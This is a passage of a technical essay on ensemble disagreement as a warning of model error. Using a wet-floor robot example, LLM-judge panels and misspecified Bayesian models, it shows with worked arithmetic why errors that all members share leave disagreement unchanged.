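# Ensemble disagreement and the errors that every model shares

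## What does disagreement among models measure?

An ensemble is a group of models, trained for the same task, whose predictions a system compares or combines. The average of their predictions is usually more accurate than a single model's prediction. Differences between the predictions can also reveal errors. If five models give five different answers to a question that has one answer, at least four of the models are wrong. Many systems therefore compute the disagreement, meaning how much the models' predictions differ on one input, and treat a high value as a sign of possible error. It is much less safe to treat a low value as a sign that the predictions are correct. Models that learned from the same data in the same way can agree closely and all be wrong, because the same error in every model (a shared error) doesn't change the differences between their predictions.

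### Where the models come from

The usual method for building an ensemble of neural networks comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Each network is trained on the whole dataset, with different random starting weights and the data in a different random order. The paper recommends five networks as a default. An older method, the bootstrap, trains each network on its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and bootstrapping made the results worse in the paper's experiments.

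Changing only the random seed is enough to make models disagree. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared image classifiers and found that networks trained from different random starts reach similar accuracy but make clearly different predictions, whereas snapshots from a single training run make nearly the same ones. This happens because many functions fit a finite training set, and each run learns one of them.

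Bayesian statistics arrives at a collection of models by another road. Each candidate model $h$ starts with a prior weight $p(h)$. After seeing data $D$, the learner multiplies that weight by the probability that $h$ gave to the data:

$$p(h \mid D) \propto p(h)\, p(D \mid h)$$

The new weights are called the posterior. Nobody can compute them exactly for a large network, so practitioners draw approximate samples or use an ensemble instead. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes a cruder, all-or-nothing version called version space learning, which keeps every model that fits all the data without a mistake and discards the rest. Each of these methods produces an uncertainty set, the models that the system treats as possibly true. Each model in an ensemble or uncertainty set is called a member.

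Hüllermeier and Waegeman also explain the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, on which most of this literature relies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process, as with a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. In their example, someone who speaks no Swahili is asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail. That person may give each answer a probability of one half, as with the coin, but a dictionary would settle the question. Researchers conventionally use the uncertainty within each ensemble member's prediction to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between members to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

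### Three ways to put a number on it

Take a warehouse robot with five models of its stopping distance. Speed is their only input, and they all learned from braking runs on dry floors. At 4 m/s they predict 1.95, 2.00, 2.05, 2.05 and 2.15 m. For numerical predictions like these the natural measure is the variance around the mean prediction $\bar f(x)$ of the $M$ members:

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^2$$

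The mean is 2.04 m. The squared deviations add up to 0.022 m², and dividing by five gives a variance of 0.0044 m². The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.07 m.

Members can also predict the noise in the outcome, such as the scatter between repeated stops at the same speed. The total variance is then the average of the members' predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted means, and only the second term measures disagreement. If each robot model predicts scatter with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the total variance is 0.0100 + 0.0044 = 0.0144 m², or a standard deviation of 0.12 m.

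When the outputs are labels, the simplest measure is the pairwise disagreement rate, the fraction of $N$ inputs on which two models choose different labels:

$$d(f_1,f_2)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[f_1(x_n)\neq f_2(x_n)\bigr]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. For an ensemble with more than two members, we average the rate over all pairs. If four of five classifiers label a photograph of a floor "dry" and the fifth labels it "wet", the fifth disagrees with each of the other four. That makes four of the ten pairs, so the rate on that photograph is 0.4. Less accurate models can disagree more often, so Fort and colleagues divide the rate by the model's error rate when they compare ways of making an ensemble diverse.

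The label alone hides how confident each member is. Mutual information takes the whole predicted distribution into account. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, write it as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

$$I = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a yes-or-no question it is $H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, measured in nats. If one member gives a probability of 0.9 that the floor is wet and another gives 0.1, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693. Each member alone has an entropy of 0.325, and the mutual information is the difference, 0.368 nats. If both members instead give 0.5, the average is still 0.5, but the mutual information is zero because the members no longer differ. *Deep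 Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as the amount by which uncertainty about the label would fall if one knew the model's parameters, which in this example means knowing which of the two members to believe.

None of these formulas uses the true answer, so a forecaster can compute them before the outcome is known, as *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) points out for an ensemble that forecasts the El Niño climate cycle. This is a large part of their appeal. A measure of joint error, by contrast, requires the true answers. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines one such measure, "average wrong agreement", and illustrates it with five models and three inputs, which give thirty pairwise comparisons. Both models choose the same wrong label in twelve of them, for a score of 0.4.

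### Disagreement as an alarm

An alarm is a rule that makes a system stop, abstain or ask for help when a measured quantity passes a threshold. Abstaining is the simplest of these responses, and *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested it with a panel of four language models from different families. On the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark, the panel was 95.6% accurate when it had to answer every problem. When it answered only if all four models agreed, it answered 85% of the problems and got 99.5% of those right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time.

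In robotics, disagreement among models often triggers a request for human help. EnsembleDAgger trains several control policies and requests a human demonstration when the variance of their proposed actions exceeds a threshold. In the experiments of *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a user then takes control, steers the robot by hand, and hands control back afterwards. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) compared the requests with the moments at which a human supervisor would step in, and found mismatches. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the variant ThriftyDAgger adds a separate trigger for states where the robot's estimated chance of finishing the task is low.

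Disagreement can also be used as a penalty in a system's reward, to discourage actions on which the members differ. The imitation-learning method DRIL trains several policies on expert demonstrations and sets a threshold at a high quantile of their variance on those demonstrations. The learner receives a negative reward when it takes an action for which the variance is above the threshold. However, *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) reports that, for one type of learner, the variance often stayed below the threshold, so the reward was almost uniformly positive.

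Houlsby and colleagues designed BALD to choose which examples to label. It picks the input with the highest mutual information, where the members are individually confident but contradict one another. Any label for that input is evidence against some of the members. If an input's label is as random as a coin toss, learning it doesn't show which member is right, and BALD gives that input a score near zero.

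### Why it seems reasonable, and how far that goes

All these uses assume that high disagreement marks inputs about which the training data provide little information. Where data are plentiful, every member has to fit them, so the members' predictions end up close together. Where data are missing, nothing constrains the predictions, and the members' different random starts should lead to different answers.

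Models can agree partly because they share a restriction, as a drawing by Hüllermeier and Waegeman shows. A learner must separate positive points from negative ones with a rectangle. If it may use only upright rectangles, all those that fit the data agree on two of three new points. If it may also use tilted rectangles, those that fit the same data disagree about each of the three points. So the earlier agreement came partly from the data and partly from the ban on tilting. If the true boundary is a tilted rectangle, the unanimous answers may be wrong.

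Neural networks are far more flexible than rectangles, but they can still share errors. According to *JUCAL* (2026), ensembles of too restricted a class, such as straight lines for a strongly curved problem, count their misfit as aleatoric noise, but this inconsistency vanishes once the models are expressive enough. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that even when the class contains the true function, finite data and regularization (the devices that keep a network from fitting noise) can pull every network away from it in the same direction. They trained an ensemble on a synthetic curve with one steep, wiggly stretch. The networks missed the curve there but still agreed closely, and their estimate of the noise rose to account for the error. I find their case stronger because networks are always trained on finite data.

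Jiménez and colleagues also object that disagreement among networks that share a dataset and differ only in random seed can show how much the training procedure matters, but not how much the answer would change with a fresh sample of data. To measure both, they drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each. An ordinary ensemble of 10 showed less variance than this reference. They advise treating estimates from such ensembles as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty.

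Even as a measure of ignorance within the set, disagreement depends on how the members were made. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, studied a case with the same numbers as the wet-floor example, where a hidden fact makes the probability of a label either 0.1 or 0.9 and the training data give no information about which. Faithful posterior samples would split between the two values, giving the correct mutual information of 0.368 nats. Networks trained to make the best single prediction all learn to predict 0.5 instead. In an ensemble of eight, the measured mutual information fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value remained 0.368. Young also derived the opposite fault for linear models with more parameters than data points. The variance among these models grows with the square of the scale of their random starting weights,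 so doubling that scale quadruples the disagreement even though the evidence is unchanged.

Comparisons on real data support the same conclusion, although they do not show that disagreement is useless. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, split the uncertainty estimates of twelve methods on ImageNet photographs into supposedly aleatoric and epistemic parts. The two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method, so in practice they carried much the same information. In *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026), a system had to choose which numerical predictions to withhold. A component trained for that choice beat the disagreement among five models on all 20 datasets. On 18 of the 20, disagreement also did worse than withholding the predictions with the widest error bars.

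### The wet floor

The warehouse engineers have set the robot's alarm to go off when the standard deviation of the five predictions exceeds 0.3 m. A robot that brakes by friction from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$ to stop, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, which is lower on slippery floors. On the dry floor $\mu$ is 0.4, so the true stopping distance at 4 m/s is 2.04 m. The ensemble members predict this distance correctly, and the alarm stays silent, as it should.

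Then someone mops the floor, and $\mu$ drops to 0.15, which increases the true distance to 5.44 m. The models still receive only the speed, 4 m/s, so they still predict between 1.95 and 2.15 m. Their standard deviation is still about 0.07 m, so the alarm does not go off. A robot that starts to brake 3 m from a shelf, with almost a metre to spare according to the predictions, hits it at about 2.7 m/s.

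| Floor | Mean prediction | Standard deviation | True distance | Alarm at 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, μ = 0.4 | 2.04 m | 0.07 m | 2.04 m | silent |
| Wet, μ = 0.15 | 2.04 m | 0.07 m | 5.44 m | silent |

The alarm correctly calculates how far apart the members' predictions are, which is about 0.07 m on either floor. Adding fifty more models from the same dry-floor runs would only make that figure more precise. The figure doesn't show whether the truth is among the predictions, and on the wet floor the truth lies some fifty standard deviations from their mean. Posterior weights don't show this either, because they rank the models in the set against one another and add up to one whether or not any of those models is true.

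## Why can the models' predictions not reveal an error they all share?

On the wet floor, the error of the average prediction rose from zero to 3.40 m while the standard deviation stayed at 0.07 m. A short algebraic result, the ambiguity decomposition, shows that this can happen with any ensemble. It comes from *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994), which uses "ambiguity" to mean the variance of the members' predictions.

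Take one input with the true value $y$. An ensemble of $J$ members makes the predictions $f_1,\dots,f_J$, with mean $\bar f$. Each member's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth:

$$f_j-y=(f_j-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$$

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is $2(\bar f-y)$ times the average of $f_j-\bar f$, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. Rearranging what is left gives

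$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}(f_j-y)^2-\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}(f_j-\bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the average prediction equals the models' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. On the wet floor, the five predictions fall short by 3.49, 3.44, 3.39, 3.39 and 3.29 m. Their average squared error is 11.5644 m², and subtracting the variance of 0.0044 m² leaves 11.56 m², the square of the average prediction's 3.40 m error. On the dry floor, the average squared error and the variance are both 0.0044 m², so the average prediction has no error.

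The truth $y$ appears in both error terms but not in the variance. The variance therefore gives only the difference between the two errors, which is 0.0044 m² on either floor, and not the size of either one. Krogh and Vedelsby needed true values to estimate the size. They trained five networks on 200 examples of a square wave, holding out 40 examples from each network for testing. They estimated the members' average error from the held-out examples and the variance from unlabeled inputs. Subtracting the variance from the average error gave a value that agreed well with the ensemble's real error.

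The identity does set a minimum for the members' error. Because a squared error cannot be negative, their average squared error is at least as large as their variance. If the robot's alarm goes off at 0.3 m, the members' root-mean-square error must be at least 0.3 m, although their average may still be correct. The same reasoning applies to counts. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) describes a test in which the model GPT-6.1 correctly listed all 173 shapes in an image, then stated counts that added up to 188. From the gap of 15, a reader who didn't know the true number could conclude that at least one of the two totals was off by 8 or more, but not which one. The gap would still have been 15 if the list and the stated counts had both missed the same ten shapes.

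### Other ways of scoring errors

This exact identity holds for squared error and an ordinary average, with equal or unequal weights. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) derives similar identities for other losses, including the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers, if the predictions are combined in a way that suits the loss. The disagreement term again does not depend on the true label.

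When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the effect of disagreement depends on the truth. Suppose three of five classifiers label a floor "dry" and two label it "wet". Six of the ten pairs disagree, so the disagreement rate is 0.6 whether the floor is dry or wet. If it is dry, 40% of the classifiers are wrong and the majority vote is right, but if it is wet, 60% are wrong and so is the vote.

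For some losses, the spread term depends on the true label. Wood, Mu and Brown (2022), in *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses*, prove exactly when this happens for classifiers that output a score whose sign gives the label. The spread term doesn't depend on the label for the logistic loss, but it does for the exponential loss behind the AdaBoost algorithm. A spread term that depends on the label can't warn of an error before the label is known, because computing it requires the label. An approximate decomposition by Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity*, covers any smooth loss, but it can be far off when several members are far from the truth.

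### Why more members do not help

The decomposition concerns a single input. To see what happens over many inputs, write each member's error as a shared error $c$ plus a member-specific error $u_j$:

$$e_j=c+u_j$$

Suppose that all these parts average zero over the inputs, are independent of one another, and that every $u_j$ has the same variance. The error of the average prediction is then $c$ plus the mean of the $u_j$. Averaging divides the variance of the member-specific part by $J$ and leaves the shared part as it was:

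$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Disagreement depends on the differences $f_j-\bar f$. Both the truth and $c$ cancel from these, leaving $u_j-\bar u$. The expected disagreement is therefore

$$\mathbb E[V]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives both formulas for ensembles of models that score a language model's answers. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 1 and the member-specific error has a variance of 0.1. The last column of the table uses a formula explained below.

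| Members | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.020 | 0.080 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.001 | 0.099 | 1.10 |

Going from 5 to 100 members lowers the error variance by less than 2%. The disagreement settles near 0.1, which is a good estimate of the member-specific variance but does not measure the shared variance. If the shared error were zero, five members would still disagree by 0.080 on average, but the error variance of their averaged prediction would be 0.02 instead of 1.02.

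In real systems, the shared part of the error can be the larger part. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines simulators of how people in different countries answer questions, and finds that 58% of the error variance was common to all the simulators. About 65% of that common part was also the same in every country, so it cancelled in comparisons between countries. The mean absolute error was 0.199 for the levels themselves and 0.166 for the comparisons. The rest of the shared error varied between countries, so it remained in the comparisons, and disagreement could not measure it. Applying the same offset to every simulator reduced the error in the levels but left every disagreement score unchanged.

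The effective number of models expresses the same loss as a count. It is the number of independent models whose average would be as accurate as that of the correlated ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, then

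$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}$$

The average of $n$ independent models would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

In the table, $\rho$ is the shared variance divided by the total, or 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. As $J$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, so here it never exceeds 1.1. The formula also applies to yes-or-no errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models that judged the same items had an average error correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. For questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.70 and 0.95. With a correlation of 0.70, any number of answers is equivalent to at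 most about 1.4 independent ones. With 0.95, the limit is about 1.05.

$\rho$ is the correlation between errors, and computing an error requires knowing the truth. Researchers often substitute a stronger model's judgement for the truth, but that model's mistakes then enter every member's measured error and look like shared error. Using this method, Afrin and Shihab measured an effective number of about 1.5 for four evaluators. If the reference model were as noisy as each evaluator, four evaluators with completely independent errors would have a measured correlation of 0.5 and an effective number of 1.6. The measured 1.5 is therefore weak evidence about how much error those evaluators share. A second reference source with independent errors could remove the distortion.

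### The same predictions under a different truth

Perhaps a cleverer statistic than the variance could extract the shared error from the predictions. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can, and the proof takes one line. Suppose several evaluators score possible answers $a$ to one prompt. Evaluator $j$ gives the score

$$r_j(a)=q(a)+b_j+e_j(a)$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b_j$ is a constant offset for that prompt, and the error $e_j$ averages zero over the answers. Pick any function $h$ that also averages zero over the answers. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error:

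$$\bigl(q(a)+h(a)\bigr)+b_j+\bigl(e_j(a)-h(a)\bigr)=r_j(a)$$

Every score is unchanged, so anything computed from the scores alone is unchanged too, including their variance, their correlations and the output of a neural network trained with them as input. The errors still average zero, but the shared error has changed. Because $h$ was arbitrary, the scores are compatible with any shared error.

Suppose every evaluator gives answer A a score of 8 and answer B a score of 6. These may be the true qualities, or A may deserve 6 and B 8, with every evaluator overrating A by 2 and underrating B by 2. The scores fit both cases equally well, but A is the better answer in the first and B in the second. The condition that $h$ averages zero is only for bookkeeping here, since the offsets $b_j$ hold the constant part of the error. In the robot's case, $h$ is the extra 3.40 m of stopping distance.

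Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, reach the same conclusion for yes-or-no decisions by any number of AI agents. They assume that the agents' outputs depend on the truth only through some shared representation, such as the features they all extract from a document. If the combined decision is a function of that representation, the same distribution of outputs is compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100%. In their example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. The nominations alone would fit an acceptance rate of 0% or 100% as well as the actual 60%.

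Their theorem also sets a minimum error rate. Suppose a group of models gets the same readings from wet and dry floors, and 10% of the floors with those readings are wet. The models will misjudge at least 10% of those floors, however many of them vote.

Some established methods do estimate error rates from agreement alone, but they assume that errors are independent, or nearly so, given the truth. Suppose two equally accurate classifiers agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent and they do better than chance, each must be 90% accurate, because both are then right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%. Now suppose both classifiers detect a proxy, such as whether a floor looks shiny, which differs from the truth on 30% of questions chosen at random. They would still agree on 82%, and the calculation would still give 90%, but that would be their accuracy about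 the proxy. Their accuracy about the truth would be only 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. As Chang and Zhang point out, the assumption that the classifiers detect the truth cannot be tested from their outputs.

### Two worlds and one alarm

Suppose the robot's models have the same training data and receive the same speed reading in two worlds, one where the floor ahead is dry and one where it is wet. Their predictions have the same distribution in both worlds, so any alarm computed from them goes off with the same probability $p$ in both. On the dry floor $p$ is the rate of false alarms, and on the wet floor $1-p$ is the rate of missed alarms. The two rates always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

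With a threshold of 0.3 m, the robot's alarm stays silent on both the wet and the dry floor, and with a threshold of 0.05 m it goes off on both. An alarm that goes off at random half the time misses half of the wet floors and stops the robot on half of the dry ones. Giving the alarm access to the members' weights, the posterior weights or the training data doesn't help, because those are also the same whether the floor is wet or dry.

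Shi and colleagues state this argument for vision models that report the objects in an image, and extend it to worlds that produce slightly different outputs. They measure the difference by the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any one event. The two error rates must then satisfy

$$\text{false alarm rate}+\text{missed alarm rate}\ \ge\ 1-\mathrm{TV}$$

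Suppose the bad world contains one extra object. Each of ten calls to the model has at most a 1% chance of reporting it, and the object doesn't otherwise affect the output. The distance is then at most 0.1, so the two rates add up to at least 0.9. More calls could raise the distance, but if the model never reports the object, the distance stays at zero however many calls are made.

The argument requires two worlds that produce the same training data and differ only where the data do not determine the answer. If half of the braking runs had been on wet floors, the engineers would have seen stops of both 2.04 m and 5.44 m at the same speed of 4 m/s. Models also trained to predict noise would have learned a mean of 3.74 m with a standard deviation of 1.70 m. They might still have agreed with one another, but the large predicted noise would have been a warning.

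A new sensor can also distinguish the worlds, but perhaps without showing whether the floor is slippery. Suppose the robot now has a camera and encounters a shiny floor for the first time. An alarm that goes off at anything unfamiliar will stop the robot. But the shine may come from water or from a varnish that grips as well as the dry floor, and the training data doesn't show which. If the alarm stops the robot for water, it will also stop it for the varnish.

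Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the condition for classifiers in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume perfect knowledge of the training distribution and of the new inputs, but not of the new inputs' labels. If the classifier can be any function, we can determine its accuracy on the new inputs only when this knowledge, together with assumptions about what has changed, fixes the probability of each label for each new input.

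A medical example shows why the assumptions matter. At one clinic, half of the patients cough, and 80% of those who cough are ill, compared with 20% of those who don't. At a second clinic, only 32% cough. If patients with and without a cough are each as likely to be ill as at the first clinic, then 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 ≈ 39% of the second clinic's patients are ill. If instead the illness is rarer there but causes coughing as often as before, 20% are ill. A classifier that labels every patient healthy therefore has an error rate of 39% in the first case and 20% in the second, even though the records of who coughs are identical.

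Estimating accuracy on new data without labels can still work well in practice. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold using labelled data from the training distribution, then predict accuracy on new data as the share of inputs whose confidence is above the threshold. Across several kinds of shift in images and text, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as earlier methods' estimates. Their theorem implies that the method fails on other shifts, and one cannot tell from the unlabelled inputs which kind of shift has occurred.

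### Assumptions that link the two parts of the error

Disagreement can measure total error if the shared and member-specific parts rise and fall together. If the engineers knew that the variance of the shared error was always ten times that of the member-specific error, as in the table, a disagreement of 0.080 among five members would imply a total error variance of 1.02, and half the disagreement would imply half the variance. But they would have to get the factor of ten from something other than the predictions. No fixed factor would work for the robot, because the same variance of 0.0044 m² occurred with a squared error of zero on one floor and 11.56 m² on the other.

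Forecasters often assume that the truth behaves like one more member of the ensemble. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026) applies this assumption to ensembles that predict river flow. If it holds, the expected squared error of the average is $1+1/J$ times the members' variance, computed by dividing by $J-1$. For the robot this gives 1.2 × 0.0055 = 0.0066 m², or a typical error of 0.08 m, and the error on the wet floor is 42 times as large. In effect, the assumption is that the members share no error. Comparing the predictions with measured flows can show that the assumption is false, because errors larger than expected indicate that the members' spread doesn't represent part of the error.

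Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a condition for ensembles that predict probabilities. He groups inputs that receive the same set of predictions from the members. The ensemble is "epistemically calibrated" if, in every group, the event happens as often as the average prediction implies. The variance of the predictions then equals the members' expected squared error, measured against the event's frequency in the group. For example, if half of the members predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the variance is 0.16. If the event happens half the time, the expected squared error is also 0.16. If it happens 90% of the time, the squared error of the average prediction adds another 0.16, so the expected squared error is twice the variance.

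This is the ambiguity decomposition again, with the error of the average assumed to be zero. Jiménez and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot be fully estimated, because the members' bias cannot be measured without knowing the truth. Hoarau considers the two positions complementary, since variance can be trusted locally wherever calibration holds. I think that is right, but we still have to check calibration, which requires outcomes. Calibration also concerns averages over a group, where errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a calibrated ensemble may still be badly wrong about a particular input.

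There is some evidence that trained networks come close to such a link. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, compared squared bias, which corresponds to the squared shared error, with variance on individual inputs. For ensembles of deep classifiers, across a variety of models and datasets, the two were approximately equal on correctly classified inputs. They also derived this alignment from the assumption that the models are well calibrated. Where the alignment holds, low disagreement goes with a low shared error. But an alarm needs to catch the inputs that the ensemble gets wrong, and the equality was found on those it gets right. Calibration on one set of inputs also doesn't guarantee calibration on another. All the braking runs the robot's engineers have were on dry floors, so confirming the link on every one of them would not show whether it holds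 on a wet floor.

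## What happens to disagreement as data accumulate when the truth is outside the set?

The robot cannot learn about braking on wet floors from more runs on dry ones, because every model already predicts the dry runs correctly. When data contradict every model, Bayesian updating still only compares the models with one another, so it moves weight to whichever one fits least badly. Disagreement shrinks as that model gains weight, even if the model is poor.

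Statisticians call a set misspecified when no model in it is the true one. The opposite assumption, realizability, is a premise of some safety guarantees for agents that ask for help. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give an example with two models of a coin. One gives heads a probability of 0.2, the other 0.8, and each starts with half the weight. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by four, and every tail divides them by four.

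Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.6, and 100 tosses give 60 heads and 40 tails. The 20 extra heads put the odds at $4^{20}$, about a trillion to one, in favour of 0.8 over 0.2. Before the first toss, the standard deviation of the two predictions was 0.3. After the tosses, the standard deviation weighted by the posterior is less than 0.000001, but the combined prediction is still 0.2 too high.

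### The closest model wins

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a model $p$ is from the true distribution $p_0$:

$$D(p_0\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_{p_0}\!\left[\ln\frac{p_0(Y)}{p(Y)}\right]$$

The average runs over data from the true distribution. The divergence is zero if the model matches the truth and positive otherwise. For the second coin model it is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.105 nats, and for the first it is 0.382. If two models $A$ and $B$ start with equal weight, then after $n$ observations

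$$\ln\frac{p(A\mid D)}{p(B\mid D)}\approx n\,\bigl[D(p_0\,\|\,p_B)-D(p_0\,\|\,p_A)\bigr]$$

With 100 tosses, the log odds are 100 × 0.277 = 27.7, and $e^{27.7}$ gives the earlier odds of about a trillion to one. Only the difference between the divergences matters, so two terrible models can produce the same odds as two good ones. Similarly, an ensemble's variance can be the same whether its average error is zero or 3.40 m.

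Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general version. Under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a group of models that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. These are the models with the smallest divergence from the truth, as Fortunati, Gini and colleagues (2017) explain in *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models*. If there is only one such model, the posterior converges to it. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found that exponential models, which include the usual models of coin tosses and normal measurements, behave well under mild assumptions.

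Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to sets of models that a finite list of parameters cannot describe. If the prior puts enough weight near the closest model and the set is not too complex, the posterior weight outside a shrinking neighbourhood of that model tends to zero. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) shows that conditions like these are necessary, giving two examples in which it is not enough for the prior to cover the closest model.

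The closest model may be good enough for the purpose. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression that wrongly assumes normally distributed noise can still recover the true curve. But the posterior concentrates on the closest model in the same way when that model is useless.

### Fitting a line to a curve

Suppose the truth is $y=x^2$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The set contains only straight lines. If the learner knows the size of the noise and assumes that it is normal, the closest line is the one with the smallest average squared error. The curve is symmetric, so the best slope is zero, and the best height is the average of $x^2$, which is 1/3. With a nearly flat prior and $n$ data points, the posterior standard deviation of the line's height at $x$ is about

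$$s(x)=0.1\sqrt{\frac{1+3x^2}{n}}$$

The 1 comes from uncertainty about the line's height in the middle of the data, and the $3x^2$ from uncertainty about its slope.

| x | Truth | Best line | Error | s(x), n = 100 | s(x), n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 3.67 | 0.036 | 0.0036 |

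At $x=2$, the prediction is wrong by about 100 standard deviations after 100 data points and by about 1,000 after 10,000. Extrapolation makes the error larger, but the line is also wrong at 0 and at 1, where the learner has plenty of data. Ranking the inputs by disagreement also gives the wrong order, since disagreement is lower at 0 than at 0.58, where the line crosses the curve and is therefore correct. The formula for $s(x)$ contains no measured value of $y$, so the learner could compute it before taking any measurements and would get the same answer whether the truth is straight or curved.

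The posterior is also the wrong width. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) prove that in smooth models with finitely many parameters, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the closest model and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. But its width needn't match how much the estimate would vary between fresh datasets. Here, fresh samples of 100 points would move the prediction at $x=2$ by about 0.14, almost four times the posterior standard deviation. The standard correction uses the actual residuals and would give 0.14; Bochkina (2022) reviews it in *Bernstein–von Mises Theorem and Misspecified Models*. With 10,000 points the corrected figure would be 0.014, still negligible beside the error of 3.67.

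So far the learner has known that the noise was 0.1. If it has to estimate the noise too, it counts the gap between line and curve as noise. The square of that gap averages 4/45, or 0.089, so the estimated noise rises to $\sqrt{0.01+0.089}\approx 0.31$. About 90% of the variance it attributes to noise is misfit. Fortunati and colleagues work through a simpler case where a learner wrongly assumes that the average of its data is zero. The estimated variance then tends to the true variance plus the square of the true average. To such a learner, a distance sensor that reads 0.3 m too far on average, with a scatter of 0.1 m, would appear to have no offset and a scatter of 0.32 m.

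The larger noise estimate correctly gives the typical size of the line's errors between −1 and 1, but at $x=2$ the truth is still almost twelve of these larger standard deviations from the line's prediction. It is also wrong to label the estimate of 0.31 as aleatoric uncertainty, because that implies nothing can reduce it, when a curved model would bring it down to 0.1.

### The same effect in neural networks

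Jiménez and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into four parts by source. Model uncertainty arises when the set does not contain the truth. Distributional uncertainty arises when new inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. Data uncertainty comes from having only one finite sample. Procedural uncertainty comes from random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

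They then split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat y$ at one input, averaging over datasets $D$ and random training choices $\gamma$:

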